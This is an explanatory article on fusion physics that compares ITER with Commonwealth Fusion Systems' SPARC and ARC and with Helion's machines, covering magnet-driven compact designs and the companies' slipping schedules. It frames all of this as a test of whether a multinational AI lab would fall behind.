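# Are private fusion companies and China overtaking ITER, and would a multinational AI lab fall behind in the same way?

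## Tokamaks, fusion gain and ITER's purpose

ITER is a fusion experiment that China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building together in Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, in southern France. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as happens in the Sun. Since the middle of the twentieth century, physicists have tried to get more energy out of the process than they put in, and ITER is meant to do that on a scale close to a power plant's. It is years late, and rivals now plan to reach some of its goals first. Many people take this as evidence about what happens when governments build something jointly, and some apply the lesson to proposals for an AI laboratory that several governments would own or steer together. Judging that argument takes some physics, because "ahead" in fusion can mean several different things.

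### How deuterium and tritium fuse

The nucleus of ordinary hydrogen is a single proton. Deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, also has one neutron, and tritium has two. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus merge, they leave a helium nucleus and a free neutron, which together weigh slightly less than the original pair. The missing mass becomes 17.6 million electronvolts of energy, a few million times what a typical chemical reaction releases per molecule. The helium nucleus carries 3.5 million electronvolts of this energy and the neutron carries 14.1 million, according to *Status of ITER* by ITER scientists Abreu and Pitts (2026).

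Much of fusion engineering follows from how the reaction's energy is split between a helium nucleus and a neutron. The helium nucleus carries an electric charge, so a magnetic field can hold it inside the fuel, where it gives up its share, about a fifth of the energy, and keeps the fuel hot. The neutron has no charge and flies straight out into the wall with the other four fifths, which a power plant would collect as heat to raise steam.

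Nuclei repel one another, and only very fast ones get close enough to fuse. Deuterium and tritium are the easiest pair to fuse, and by Abreu and Pitts's figures they are about a hundred times more likely to react than two deuterium nuclei. Most of the field prefers them for this reason, as Xie (2024) explains in *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles*, although his own company is pursuing a different fuel. But the neutrons from the reaction make the machine radioactive, and tritium barely exists in nature. ITER's *FAQs* put the tritium stock from the world's heavy-water fission reactors at no more than 20 kilograms in any year, so a fusion industry would have to breed its own from lithium. Experimenters therefore start with ordinary hydrogen or deuterium and leave deuterium-tritium (D-T) operation until they trust the machine.

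### How a tokamak holds the fuel

D-T fusion needs a temperature of about 150 million °C. At that temperature the gas becomes a plasma of free nuclei and electrons, which no solid container could hold. Charged particles circle around magnetic field lines as they travel along them, so a tokamak uses magnetic fields to keep the plasma off its walls.

*The Tokamak* (Voss, 2026) builds up the design from the simplest magnetic container, a long straight coil. Particles follow the field along the coil and escape at the ends. Joining the ends into a ring stops this leak, but the windings crowd together at the ring's inner edge, so the field is stronger there and weakens with distance from the centre. Particles orbit more tightly where the field is stronger, and this mismatch makes nuclei drift up or down and electrons drift the opposite way. The separated charges set up an electric field that pushes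 the whole plasma outwards into the wall.

Twisting the field solves this problem. A second field, running the short way around the ring, combines with the first so that the field lines wind around like the stripes on a candy cane bent into a circle. A particle following such a line passes through the top and bottom of the ring in turn, so its drift averages out. In a tokamak, a large electric current in the plasma itself produces the second field. The central solenoid, a coil in the hole of the ring, drives this current the way one winding of a transformer drives current in another. Further coils outside control the plasma's shape and position. *The tokamak*, from the French atomic energy agency CEA, gives the usual current as several million amperes; ITER's is to reach 15 million.

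A transformer works only while the current in its first winding is changing, which is one reason tokamaks run in pulses. The plasma current also heats the plasma, just as a current heats a wire, but this effect fades as the temperature rises. The rest of the heat has to come from beams of fast neutral atoms and from radio waves or microwaves.

Soviet physicists pioneered the tokamak (the name is a Russian acronym for a ring-shaped chamber with magnetic coils). Groups around the world have since built roughly two hundred, according to *Creating a Star* (2023), an overview from US ITER, the American office that supplies the project. ITER's designers chose the tokamak because physicists understood it best, though another way of confining a plasma may eventually make a better power plant.

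### Temperature, density and confinement time

In 1955 the British physicist John Lawson showed that three quantities determine whether a fusion plasma can release at least as much energy as its heating uses. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) reviews the criterion and the values that experiments have achieved. Temperature determines how many collisions are energetic enough to cause fusion. Density determines how often nuclei collide. The energy confinement time measures how well the plasma keeps its heat, and equals the plasma's stored energy divided by the power needed to keep that energy constant. A plasma that stores 300 megajoules and loses 100 megawatts (MW) has a confinement time of three seconds, however long the pulse lasts.

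A heat balance shows why a very high value of density, temperature or confinement time cannot easily make up for a low value of another. Near 150 million °C, the helium nuclei heat the plasma at a rate roughly proportional to the square of density times the square of temperature. The plasma loses heat at a rate proportional to density times temperature, divided by confinement time. Dividing the heat supplied by the heat lost leaves density × temperature × confinement time, which physicists call the triple product. The higher it is, the larger the share of the plasma's heat losses that fusion replaces. That share reaches one at ignition, when the plasma needs no outside heating. This relation holds only in a limited range of temperatures. In a colder plasma the reaction rate collapses, and extra density cannot make up for it.

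According to ITER's glossary, the triple product rose ten-thousandfold over thirty years of experiments, and a power plant needs a further increase of less than tenfold. Wurzel and Hsu caution that the Lawson criterion is one of many equally important tests of whether a design could become a commercial plant.

The two ways to raise the confinement time are to make the plasma larger and to strengthen the magnetic field. A larger plasma loses heat more slowly because it has less surface for its volume. ITER's plasma will be 830 cubic metres, about six times the volume of the plasma in Japan's JT-60SA, the largest tokamak now running.

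### Fusion gain

Fusion gain, written Q, is the fusion power that a plasma releases divided by the heating power that the operators put into it. ITER's design target makes the standard example:

Q = 500 MW of fusion power ÷ 50 MW of heating = 10

Of those 500 MW, neutrons carry 400 MW out of the plasma and helium nuclei deposit the other 100 MW in it. With 50 MW of outside heating, the plasma receives 150 MW, two thirds of it from its own reactions. For any gain Q, the self-heated share is Q ÷ (Q + 5), which is half at a Q of 5. Above that, physicists call the plasma "burning", meaning that its own fusion reactions supply most of its heating.

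By the same formula, self-heating covers only a sixth of the losses at a Q of 1, called breakeven. That share rises in proportion to the triple product, so reaching ITER's target, a Q of 10, takes about four times the triple product needed for breakeven.

No tokamak has reached breakeven. JET, a European machine in England that closed in 2023, set the record in 1997, when it produced 16 MW of fusion power from 24 MW of heating, a Q of 0.67. By the formula, JET's self-heating was about 12%, which fits the under 13% that the physicist Hawryluk gives for the D-T experiments of that generation. The National Ignition Facility in the United States passed a Q of 1 in late 2022, when 2.05 megajoules of laser light released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy. It crushes tiny fuel capsules with lasers and doesn't use magnetic confinement, so its result does not show that a tokamak can do the same.

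ITER's designers limited its target gain to a Q of 10 because of cost, according to *The Tao of Q* by Coblentz (2017), then the project's head of communication. A higher gain needs a larger machine or a stronger magnetic field, and a Q of 10 was enough for the science. The members cut back an earlier, larger design to save money.

"First plasma", the first time a machine holds any plasma, is a much more modest milestone that requires neither tritium nor fusion-grade temperatures. ITER's 2016 plan scheduled it for 2025, at low energy and low current, with years of further assembly to follow. The current plan drops that step and starts later with a more complete machine. D-T operation, which is required for a Q of 10, is now due to begin in 2039.

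### Why a gain of 10 is not net electricity

Q is the ratio of the heat fusion releases to the heat that enters the plasma. It leaves out the electricity the heating systems waste, the power for the magnets, pumps and refrigerators, and the loss in turning heat back into electricity. Net electricity is what remains after the plant has powered itself.

*ITER Power Values* (Krivit, 2018), by a journalist who has persistently criticized how ITER's promoters describe it, reproduces a power balance from the Japanese JT-60 fusion group. ITER's heating systems are about 40% efficient, so delivering 50 MW to the plasma takes about 125 MW of electricity. Other needs bring the site's demand during a pulse to about 200 MW. Nuclear reactions in the surrounding materials add about a fifth to the 500 MW of fusion power, making 600 MW of heat. Turbines that convert a third of that heat would generate about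 200 MW of electricity, so ITER's net electrical output would be roughly zero.

Holding the heating and the site's demand fixed, the same arithmetic for other gains looks like this:

| Fusion gain (Q) | Fusion power | Electricity, if converted | Left after the site's 200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 MW | 20 MW | −180 MW |
| 10 | 500 MW | 200 MW | 0 MW |
| 25 | 1,250 MW | 500 MW | +300 MW |

These figures are rough, since a real plant with a Q of 25 would consume a different amount of power. The 200 MW is also disputed. Krivit puts the input at about 300 MW, citing three senior fusion physicists and a 2001 German parliamentary document, which would leave ITER some 100 MW short. *Feeding the beast*, an IFPiLM article on the site's power lines, puts average demand during pulses at three to four times the 100 MW of an older French tokamak, which would also leave ITER without a surplus. EUROfusion,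 the consortium that runs Europe's fusion research, says that a power plant needs a Q between 10 and 50.

ITER will have no turbines, because it will run in short experimental pulses and generating equipment would have added cost while producing very little electricity. ITER acknowledges that its energy balance covers only the plasma, and that the plant around it, with its redundant systems and unusual number of instruments, is inherently inefficient. Krivit complains that for years the project's publicity blurred this distinction and let the public believe that ITER would produce ten times the power it consumed. His examples support his criticism of the wording, but they are not evidence against the design, whose 2001 technical objectives clearly specified 500 MW of fusion power from 50 MW of injected heating.

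### What ITER was set up to show

The treaty behind ITER gives it the task of demonstrating "the scientific and technological feasibility of fusion energy for peaceful purposes". The project has five goals. ITER should hold a D-T plasma that mostly heats itself. It should produce 500 MW of fusion power at a Q of 10, in pulses of 400 seconds or more. It should run the main technologies of a power plant together in one machine, test ways of breeding tritium from lithium, and show that a fusion device can operate safely. Generating electricity is left to later demonstration plants. The members also chose to divide the manufacture of the main components among themselves so that each would gain the skills to build its own plant.

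ITER grew out of an earlier project that was never built. In 1978 the Soviet scientist Evgeny Velikhov proposed that countries design and build an experimental reactor together, and the International Atomic Energy Agency hosted a decade of workshops on it, under the name INTOR. By 1985 the participants feared that they were producing only a study. That November, at their first summit, in Geneva, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to President Ronald Reagan. Their closing statement called for the "widest practicable development of international cooperation" in fusion. This was the last item on a long list, and *40 years ago in Geneva* (ITER, 2025) recounts that both men were looking for ways to ease the Cold War, so diplomacy was part of ITER's purpose from the start.

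A year later the Soviet Union, the United States, the European Union and Japan agreed to pursue a design, and they began work on it in 1988. The United States left after the engineering phase ended in 1998, and the remaining parties approved a final design in 2001. American physicists then compared three ways of studying a burning plasma and recommended ITER's. The United States rejoined in 2003, the same year China and South Korea joined. India followed in 2005, when the members also chose the French site. All seven signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006, twenty-one years after Geneva, and ITER's *History* dates the organisation's formal start to October 2007.

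### The argument from ITER to AI

People who cite ITER as a warning against a multinational AI lab rarely spell the argument out. It has three premises:

1. **Others are overtaking ITER.** An American company, Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and a Chinese state institute in Hefei each plan to reach net fusion energy, in the sense of a Q above 1, before ITER does.
2. **ITER's governance is the reason.** Seven members share the decisions, costs and contracts, and this sharing has made the project slow, more than the difficulty of the machine or the age of its design.
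3. **A multinational AI lab would be in the same position.** A laboratory that several governments own or steer jointly would suffer the same delays, and private companies or single states would pass it.

The conclusion that a multinational AI lab would fall behind depends on three claims, which are that ITER is falling behind, that its governance is the cause, and that training AI models is enough like building a reactor for the comparison to hold. Someone can accept the first and still blame the engineering, or accept the first two and still doubt the third.

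## How stronger magnets allow a smaller tokamak

The American company in that first premise, Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS), is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts and expects it to pass a Q of 1. SPARC's plasma will have about a fortieth of the volume of ITER's, but its designers predict about the same Q because its magnetic field is a little over twice as strong, and fusion power rises much faster than the field does.

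### Why power rises so steeply with the field

A plasma pushes outwards like any hot gas, with a pressure proportional to its density times its temperature. The magnetic field around it pushes back with a pressure of B² ÷ 2μ₀, where B is the field strength in tesla (T) and μ₀ is a physical constant. Physicists call the ratio of the two pressures beta:

β = plasma pressure ÷ (B² ÷ 2μ₀)

Operators cannot raise beta above a few per cent without making the plasma unstable. *Steady State versus Pulsed Tokamak Reactors* (Segal, Cerfon and Freidberg, 2020) gives the usual limit, in per cent, as 2.8 times the plasma current in millions of amperes, divided by the field in teslas and by the plasma's minor radius in metres (the radius of the tube, not of the ring). The limit is 3.5% for SPARC and 4.0% for ITER, so the two machines have similar limits.

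Fusion power per cubic metre rises roughly with the square of density times temperature, as in the earlier heat balance, and so with the square of the plasma's pressure. At a fixed beta, the pressure rises with B². Therefore:

fusion power per cubic metre ∝ (plasma pressure)² ∝ β² × B⁴

Doubling the field at the same beta multiplies the power from each cubic metre by 16.

### SPARC and ITER side by side

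*Overview of the SPARC tokamak* (Creely, Greenwald and colleagues, 2020) gives the design values of both machines. The major radius in the table is the distance from the centre of the ring to the centre of the plasma.

| | SPARC | ITER | SPARC ÷ ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major radius | 1.85 m | 6.2 m | 0.3 |
| Plasma volume | 20 m³ | 830 m³ | 0.024 |
| Field at the plasma's centre | 12.2 T | 5.3 T | 2.3 |
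| Fusion power | 140 MW | 500 MW | 0.28 |
| Fusion power per cubic metre | 7 MW | 0.6 MW | 12 |
| Predicted Q | 11 | 10 | 1.1 |
| Time at full power | 10 s | 400 s | 0.025 |

At equal beta (the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure), fusion power per cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field. SPARC's field is 2.3 times ITER's, so it would release 28 times as much power per cubic metre. That is about 17 MW per cubic metre, or some 340 MW in all, but Creely and colleagues predict only 140 MW.

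The main reason for the gap is that SPARC would run at a beta of 1.2%, about a third of its limit, while ITER would run closer to its own limit. Power scales with the square of beta, so this has a large effect. The low beta is partly a choice. Creely and colleagues calculate that a denser plasma could release more than 250 MW with Q still around 10, but the neutrons would then probably heat the magnets beyond what the design allows. The low beta also keeps the plasma well away from instability.

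A small plasma loses its heat sooner, so high power density alone does not produce a high gain. A stronger field also slows this loss, because it tightens the circles that particles trace around the field lines, and heat leaks outwards in steps that shrink with those circles. A plasma holds its heat better the more circles fit across it, and at a given temperature that number is proportional to minor radius times field. For South Korea's KSTAR tokamak, which has nearly the same major radius as SPARC, this product is 0.5 m × 3.5 T, or about 1.8 T·m. It is 7 T·m for SPARC and 10.6 T·m for ITER. By this measure SPARC is much closer to ITER than to existing tokamaks of its own size.

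### Why ITER's designers settled for a weaker field

Copper coils can produce strong fields for a few seconds, but a power plant with copper coils would struggle to generate more electricity than its magnets consumed. ITER's designers therefore wanted superconductors, which carry current without loss as long as the temperature, the current and the magnetic field all stay below certain limits. The best one available was niobium-tin, which in practice worked up to about 13 T. A tokamak's main coils produce their strongest field at their inner legs, in the hole of the ring, and the field weakens in inverse proportion to the distance from the ring's centre. A limit of 13 T at the coil therefore allows only 5 or 6 T in the middle of the plasma.

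Creely and colleagues, engineers for a competitor, calculate that a tokamak with a 5.3 T field needs a major radius of about 6 m to reach a Q of 10. By that calculation, ITER was the smallest machine that could meet its target with the magnets of its day. They add that anything so large is bound to be slow and expensive to build, and that political and organisational factors arising from its scale also contributed. This complicates the second premise, because they attribute part of ITER's slowness to the superconductors of the 1990s rather than to its governance.

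Physicists knew even then that a stronger field would permit a much smaller machine. FIRE, an American design with copper coils, aimed for a Q of 10 at 10 T with a major radius of 2.14 m. Ignitor, an Italian design, aimed for a Q of 9 at 13 T with a major radius of 1.32 m. These were the two alternatives to ITER in the American comparison, which recommended ITER, and nobody built either.

A different superconductor, rare-earth barium copper oxide (REBCO), made stronger magnets possible. REBCO is a ceramic high-temperature superconductor (HTS), which needs less extreme cooling than niobium-tin and keeps working in much stronger fields. Because it is brittle, manufacturers deposit a thin film of it on a metal tape, which engineers wind into coils. Segal and colleagues put the practical limit at about 23 T at the coil. Manufacturers began to supply good tape in large quantities only in the years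 before SPARC was designed, long after the parties had approved ITER's design in 2001.

SPARC needs a field of 12.2 T at 1.85 m from the ring's centre. By the inverse-distance rule, the field is 17.6 T at the inner edge of the plasma, and the coils are even closer to the centre. The design therefore depended on a large REBCO coil that worked at about 20 T. CFS designed SPARC jointly with the fusion centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and their prototype coil reached 20 T in 2021. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), an article on the company's own site, its chief scientist recalls that early reviewers doubted the magnets, not the plasma physics.

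The prototype's windings had no insulation between them, which lets current flow around a damaged spot. This suits coils with a steady current, but the central solenoid has to change its current quickly, so CFS uses a cable-based design there, which it tested in 2024. By August 2026, CFS had tested 13 production coils of the main type, out of the 18 in the 2020 design, and it reports that they perform almost identically. These results are strong, but nobody has yet run coils of this strength together around a D-T plasma.

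### How the designers predicted SPARC's gain

The prediction starts from a formula for the energy confinement time:

τ = 0.0562 × H × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × P^−0.69 × R^1.97 × κ^0.78 × ε^0.58 × M^0.19

Here τ is the confinement time in seconds, I the plasma current, B the magnetic field, n the density, P the power the plasma loses across its edge, and R the major radius. The plasma's elongation is κ, the ratio of its minor to its major radius is ε, and the average mass of its nuclei is M. H is a correction factor, equal to 1 when the plasma holds its heat as well as the formula predicts. The exponent on B is small, so a stronger field improves confinement mostly by allowing more current. The current a tokamak can carry before the plasma becomes unstable is roughly proportional to its field.

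Physicists fitted these exponents to experimental data rather than deriving them from theory. The data came from tokamaks that public laboratories had run for decades, including JET, ASDEX Upgrade in Germany, JT-60U in Japan, and DIII-D and Alcator C-Mod in the United States. The physicists did this work for ITER, and CFS used the resulting formula to predict its own machine's performance.

Creely and colleagues fixed SPARC's size, field, current and shape, then varied the plasma's density and temperature. For each combination they calculated the fusion power, the heat the helium nuclei would supply and, from the formula, the heat the plasma would lose. The heating systems have to replace the lost heat that the helium nuclei don't. The team ruled out combinations that needed more than SPARC's 25 MW of radio-frequency heating or had too little power to sustain H-mode, a state in which an insulating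 layer forms at the plasma's edge. At the combination they chose, the plasma releases 140 MW of fusion power while receiving 11.1 MW from the radio-frequency system and 1.7 MW from its own current, which gives a Q of 11.

A separate simulation of turbulence and heat flow, based on physical equations, gave a Q of about 9. The result is still sensitive to its assumptions. Q would fall to about 4 if the plasma had a uniform density, which the designers consider unrealistic. It would be 2.2 without H-mode, and 1.6 in H-mode at a reduced field of 8 T. The designers still project a Q above 2, SPARC's official goal, with an H of 0.7, which is two standard deviations below the database average. Q stays above 1 in all these cases, but a Q of 11 requires the plasma to behave about as well as the formula predicts.

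Creely and colleagues also found 25 JET pulses that nearly match SPARC's planned plasma in the ratios that govern its behaviour, such as density relative to its limit. They conclude that SPARC needs no new plasma physics apart from the effects of the fast helium nuclei. That is a big exception, because at a Q of 11 the helium nuclei would supply about 69% of the plasma's heating, and no tokamak has got much beyond 12%. The formula and the simulations are both based on plasmas heated by outside systems, so experiments have tested the forecast least above a Q of about 5.

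SPARC's designers also drew on the D-T experience of JET and its American counterpart TFTR, and on design work for ITER. ARC, the power plant that CFS plans to build after SPARC, also relies on earlier work. The first ARC design came out of a university design class, according to *Compact Experimental Negative TriAngUlarity Reactor (CENTAUR)* (Freiberger, Bursch and colleagues, 2026). *Constraints on the magnetic field evolution in tokamak power plants* (Boozer, 2026) describes the basis of ARC as extrapolation from decades of experiments by thousands of people. If CFS overtakes ITER with SPARC, it will have used results that governments paid for, including ITER's own preparatory work.

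### What the ARC papers of 2026 add

In June 2026 CFS published five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics. They have 58 co-authors, most of them at universities, according to POWER Magazine. The papers extend the physics case from an experiment that makes ten-second pulses to a plant that sells electricity.

*Steady state, core, operational optimization of an ARC-like tokamak* (2026) gives the current design as a major radius of 4.62 m, a field of 11.4 T and a plasma current of 12 million amperes. Predicted fusion power ranges from about 900 to 1,300 MW, with the more detailed models generally towards the lower end. With the planned 21.5 MW of radio-frequency heating, even 900 MW would mean a gain of about 40. If ARC's plasma has proportions similar to ITER's, it would release roughly twice the power in about a quarter of the volume. The conference talk *ARC Physics Basis Overview* gives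 the company's target as 400 MW of net electricity, in pulses, with an H of 0.9.

SPARC's designers chose its size with the fitted formula and then checked it with simulations, while ARC's designers used simulations of heat flow from the start. Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *New physics papers lay firm foundation for CFS’ ARC fusion power plant* describes a single set of simulation tools that can evaluate each new version of the design. Using simulations this way reduces the need to extrapolate from a formula, but it does not replace a test on a burning plasma, and the company acknowledges that it will have things to learn from SPARC.

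ARC has also grown since 2020, when Creely and colleagues described it as similar in size to JET, whose major radius was about 3 m. Segal and colleagues offer a likely reason. They calculated that a pulsed reactor with 500 MW of fusion power would need an H of about 1.3, well above the database average. Every design they found in the literature assumed a similarly optimistic H, was too large or had too little gain. ARC's designers assume a more cautious H and accept a bigger, more powerful machine. Strong magnets still make ARC much smaller than ITER, but the reduction in size is less dramatic for a power plant than for SPARC.

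### Risks that grow as the machine shrinks

**Exhaust heat.** Creely and colleagues estimate that about 29 MW would cross the edge of SPARC's plasma. The magnetic field guides this heat to the divertor, the armoured part of the vessel that receives the exhaust, in a layer they expect to be about 0.2 millimetres thick. The heat flow along the field lines would reach around 10 gigawatts per square metre, more than a hundred times the flow from the Sun's surface. They mainly plan to sweep the exhaust back and forth across the divertor so that no spot takes the full load for long. They size each divertor to handle an uneven split of exhaust between the top and bottom of the vessel. They can also add impurities that radiate heat away before it reaches the divertor, since SPARC can lose some confinement and still exceed a Q of 2. The 0.2 millimetre figure is an extrapolation, and some simulations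 predict a considerably wider layer.

CENTAUR, a tokamak designed by Freiberger and colleagues, flips the usual D-shaped cross-section of the plasma, which spreads the exhaust heat more widely and avoids the bursts that come with H-mode. These benefits may mean a lower Q. The machine is close to SPARC in size and field, at 2 m and 10.9 T, but its designers predict a Q of only 1.3.

The magnetic pressure on a coil grows with the square of the field, from about 660 times atmospheric pressure at 13 T to about 1,600 times at 20 T. A smaller machine also has less room for the steel that must withstand this pressure. CFS addresses this with structural analysis and the coil tests. Segal and colleagues note that a pulsed plant stresses its structure repeatedly, and they find that the best field for its main coils is below the maximum that REBCO allows. Neutrons also heat the coils, and a compact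 machine has little space for shielding between the plasma and the magnets. SPARC's designers fill much of that space with shielding and accept the limit on fusion power.

In a disruption, an instability destroys the plasma's confinement, and the plasma's heat reaches the wall within about a thousandth of a second. The plasma current then dies away in a few thousandths of a second. This induces currents and large forces in the surrounding metal, and it can accelerate some electrons to nearly the speed of light, forming a beam that can melt what it hits. A strong field makes disruptions rarer, because the plasma can run far from its pressure and density limits, but it also increases the forces. SPARC's designers assume that one in ten full-power pulses will disrupt, and they are building the vessel to withstand the forces. They also plan to inject gas that radiates the plasma's heat evenly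 over the wall.

Gas injection alone may not be enough to protect ARC's wall during a disruption. Sweeney, who leads the disruption paper, reported in a conference talk that simulations with only gas injection might still produce an electron beam, which could melt the wall to a depth of millimetres. His team proposes an optional extra coil. The disruption would drive a current in this coil, and the coil's lopsided field would scatter the fast electrons before they formed a beam. *Disruption dynamics during the first operation of a Runaway Electron Mitigation Coil* reports the first use of such a coil on a tokamak. *Electromagnetic Design of a Runaway Electron Mitigation Coil Option for ARC* reports a check of the model for ARC's coil against HBT-EP, a small experiment at Columbia University, where the coil current reached about 15% of the pre-disruption plasma current. Because HBT-EP is far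 smaller than ARC, the check is better evidence for the electromagnetic model than for the coil's ability to protect a full-size wall.

Boozer considers these problems much more serious for ARC than for SPARC. A ten-second pulse that ended in a disruption could still demonstrate high gain, as long as it did not wreck the machine. A power plant could not tolerate frequent disruptions, because crews would have to keep replacing components that neutrons had made brittle. He also argues that the central solenoid can sustain a power plant's pulse for only tens of minutes, and that the triple product in existing tokamaks deteriorates over about ten seconds, the length of SPARC's full-power pulse. Boozer is best known for his work on stellarators, a rival to the tokamak that needs no large plasma current, and a paper in the journal *Nuclear Fusion* disputes his analysis of disruptions. Still, SPARC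 could help to answer his question about pulse length, and he asks whether CFS should make that an objective before settling ARC's design.

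## What private fusion companies have promised and delivered

Nobody can settle Boozer's questions until SPARC runs, and CFS has moved the reactor's start date twice, from 2025 to 2026 and then to 2027. The evidence on private companies varies a lot in quality. Independent specialists have vetted the peer-reviewed papers, and outside experts who inspect hardware or test data can confirm that a component works. But nearly every date is a company's own forecast, often made while it was raising money.

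### SPARC's dates and money

The Tech (2018), MIT's student newspaper, reported in March 2018 that CFS and MIT expected to spend three years developing the magnets before building SPARC. They hoped ARC would be on the grid within 15 years, or by about 2033. That November, the American Physical Society's *A Faster, Cheaper Path to Fusion Energy* (2018) gave 2025 as the target for having SPARC running.

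The prototype magnet coil reached 20 T on schedule in September 2021, and MIT News' *MIT-designed project achieves major advance toward fusion energy* (2021) still gave 2025 as the target for completing SPARC. Three months later CFS raised $1.8 billion and predicted that SPARC would produce net fusion power from deuterium-tritium fuel in 2025, according to Physics Today's *Investors flock to MIT fusion spinoff* (2021).

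The machine itself has taken longer. The table shows what the company was saying at each point.

| Date of statement | Share of work done | SPARC starts | Q above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | – | 2025 | – |
| Late 2021 | – | 2025 | 2025 |
| August 2025 | 65% | 2026 | 2027 |
| January 2026 | 70% | 2027 | – |
| April 2026 | over 75% | 2027 | no year given |
| July 2026 | 80% | no new date | – |
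| September 2026 | "nearly complete" | 2027 | 2027 |

The 2025 figures come from *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises $863 Million*, a summary by the news aggregator Particle.news. Commonwealth's marketing chief gave the new date in January in the Los Angeles Times' *The 'Power Move'* (2026). Its chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, repeated it in April in a Reuters report carried by Air Freight News (2026). Also in April, its chief scientist, Brandon Sorbom, promised a Q above 1 "as fast as humanly possible" after first plasma (quoted in Mentat, 2026).

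Mumgaard gave the 80% figure at the end of July, on a call about a new funding round. He said there were no updates on the completion date, "but it's closing in" (POWER Magazine, *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*). Fusion Energy Base reported that construction should finish in early to mid 2027. A month later Shankland, writing for the company, promised operations "in coming months". On 30 September Sorbom again said 2027 (Khaleej Times, *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura*, 2026), and in October UA.News' *CFS to receive $85 million in the US for fusion energy chips*, citing TechCrunch, still put the launch in the following year.

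Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *Our SPARC fusion facility is now about 75% done* describes the percentage as an estimate that combines engineering, procurement, manufacturing and assembly, so it isn't the share of the tokamak already assembled. When it stood at 75%, only two of the 18 main magnets were in the hall where the tokamak is being built. The figure rose by 15 points in the eleven months to July 2026. At that pace the last 20 points would take until about October 2027, which is later than Fusion Energy Base's date and leaves little room for a first plasma that year. This is only a rough check, because final assembly could go faster or slower than the purchasing and manufacturing before it.

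A smaller promise has probably slipped already. In January, Nuclear Engineering International (2026) reported that Mumgaard expected to install all 18 magnets by the end of the summer. By late August, the company had tested 13.

SPARC's 2027 target for net gain (Q above 1) looks less secure than its 2027 start date. In August 2025 the company planned to start SPARC in 2026 and reach net gain in 2027. The start has since moved back a year, but in September 2026 International Business Times' *Hyundai Joins Bill Gates-Backed Fusion Startup Commonwealth Fusion Systems* still reported a 2027 target for net gain. If net gain still came a year after the start, it would come in 2028.

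Daniel Jassby, a retired physicist from the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, thinks even that is far too early. He told Physics Today in 2021 that CFS's investors "are being grossly misled about the time scales required". JET and TFTR were then the only machines that had used tritium, and each had first run on hydrogen and deuterium for ten years. Even if CFS halved this period, he argued, SPARC probably wouldn't use tritium before 2032. His estimate implies that SPARC would start running in about 2027, which is now the company's date.

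The ten years that JET and TFTR took are a poor guide to SPARC, because they were general research machines and CFS wants one result quickly. CFS also has its radioactive-materials licence, and its magnets give it several ways to reach a Q above 1. But the company plans to start with an easy first plasma and raise the power in stages, and a new tokamak with a new kind of magnet is likely to need repairs. Reaching that Q within a few months would be remarkably quick. If Jassby is even half right, it will happen around the end of the decade.

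CFS has raised about $4 billion, which it puts at 30% of all the capital the fusion industry has raised, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion*. In 2018 it estimated that SPARC would cost $400 million. In 2021 it raised $1.8 billion to build and run SPARC and begin work on ARC. These totals also cover factories and magnet development, so SPARC's own cost is unclear, but it has almost certainly passed the 2018 estimate. The company is putting all of the newest $1 billion into ARC, and Fusion Energy Base reports that this will not fully fund the plant.

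CFS still expects its ARC power plant in the early 2030s, although its SPARC experiment has slipped by two years. That leaves two years less to learn from SPARC before ARC is due. In September, before knowing how SPARC performs, the company ordered magnet tape for ARC, roughly twice the amount in SPARC. Deliveries could come within one or two years.

Outsiders have checked the magnets more thoroughly than any other part of CFS's work. MIT and CFS published six peer-reviewed papers on the 2021 test. A panel of independent reviewers for the US Department of Energy then validated the results, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. Another panel of 14 experts examined the early design of ARC, according to Commonwealth Fusion Systems' *SPARC progress, DOE Milestone approvals reflect CFS power plant maturity*. The peer-reviewed papers on SPARC's and ARC's plasmas are predictions. The completion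 percentages and dates come only from the company, which was right about the magnet but whose date for SPARC was off by at least two years.

### Helion's retreat from net electricity

Helion, a company in Everett, Washington, has made bolder promises than CFS. Its machines, which are not tokamaks, use magnetic fields to fire two plasmas at each other from opposite ends of a chamber and then squeeze the merged plasma. When the plasma expands, it pushes back against the field and drives a current in the surrounding coils, so Helion hopes to collect electricity without a steam turbine.

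Helion first said that its seventh prototype, Polaris, would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024 (Neuhauser 2026, *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*). Almost every other developer was aiming for the 2030s at the earliest. Net electricity is also a much harder target than the Q above 1 that CFS wants SPARC to reach.

Polaris missed that date. In February 2026 Helion announced that the machine had achieved measurable D-T fusion and a plasma temperature of 150 million °C. Techniques de l'Ingénieur (2026), a French engineering publication, reported both as firsts for a private company. They are real steps if the announcement is accurate, but they are weak evidence of gain. Temperature is only one of Lawson's three quantities, and "measurable" fusion can release a tiny fraction of the energy put into the plasma. JET had produced 16 MW from the same fuel 29 years earlier.

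In the same year, Helion changed the goal for Polaris from "net electricity" to "demonstrating electricity from fusion". Polaris could meet the new goal by recovering any amount of fusion energy as electricity. The company said on its website that "net electricity" was poorly defined and caused confusion. Neuhauser points out that the term is in common use.

Helion also softened its promise for Orion, the power plant it is building to supply Microsoft. As late as December 2025, Helion said on its website that Orion would produce at least 50 MW of electricity after an initial ramp-up. The company has since removed a prediction that the plant would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now says on the site that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, without defining the phrase. At a conference in the summer of 2026, Helion's public affairs director ruled out 50 MW in 2028, and full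 power will not come before 2029 or 2030. She said the Microsoft contract requires Orion to be connected to the grid and operating by the end of 2028. Neuhauser could not establish whether that requires it to supply any power.

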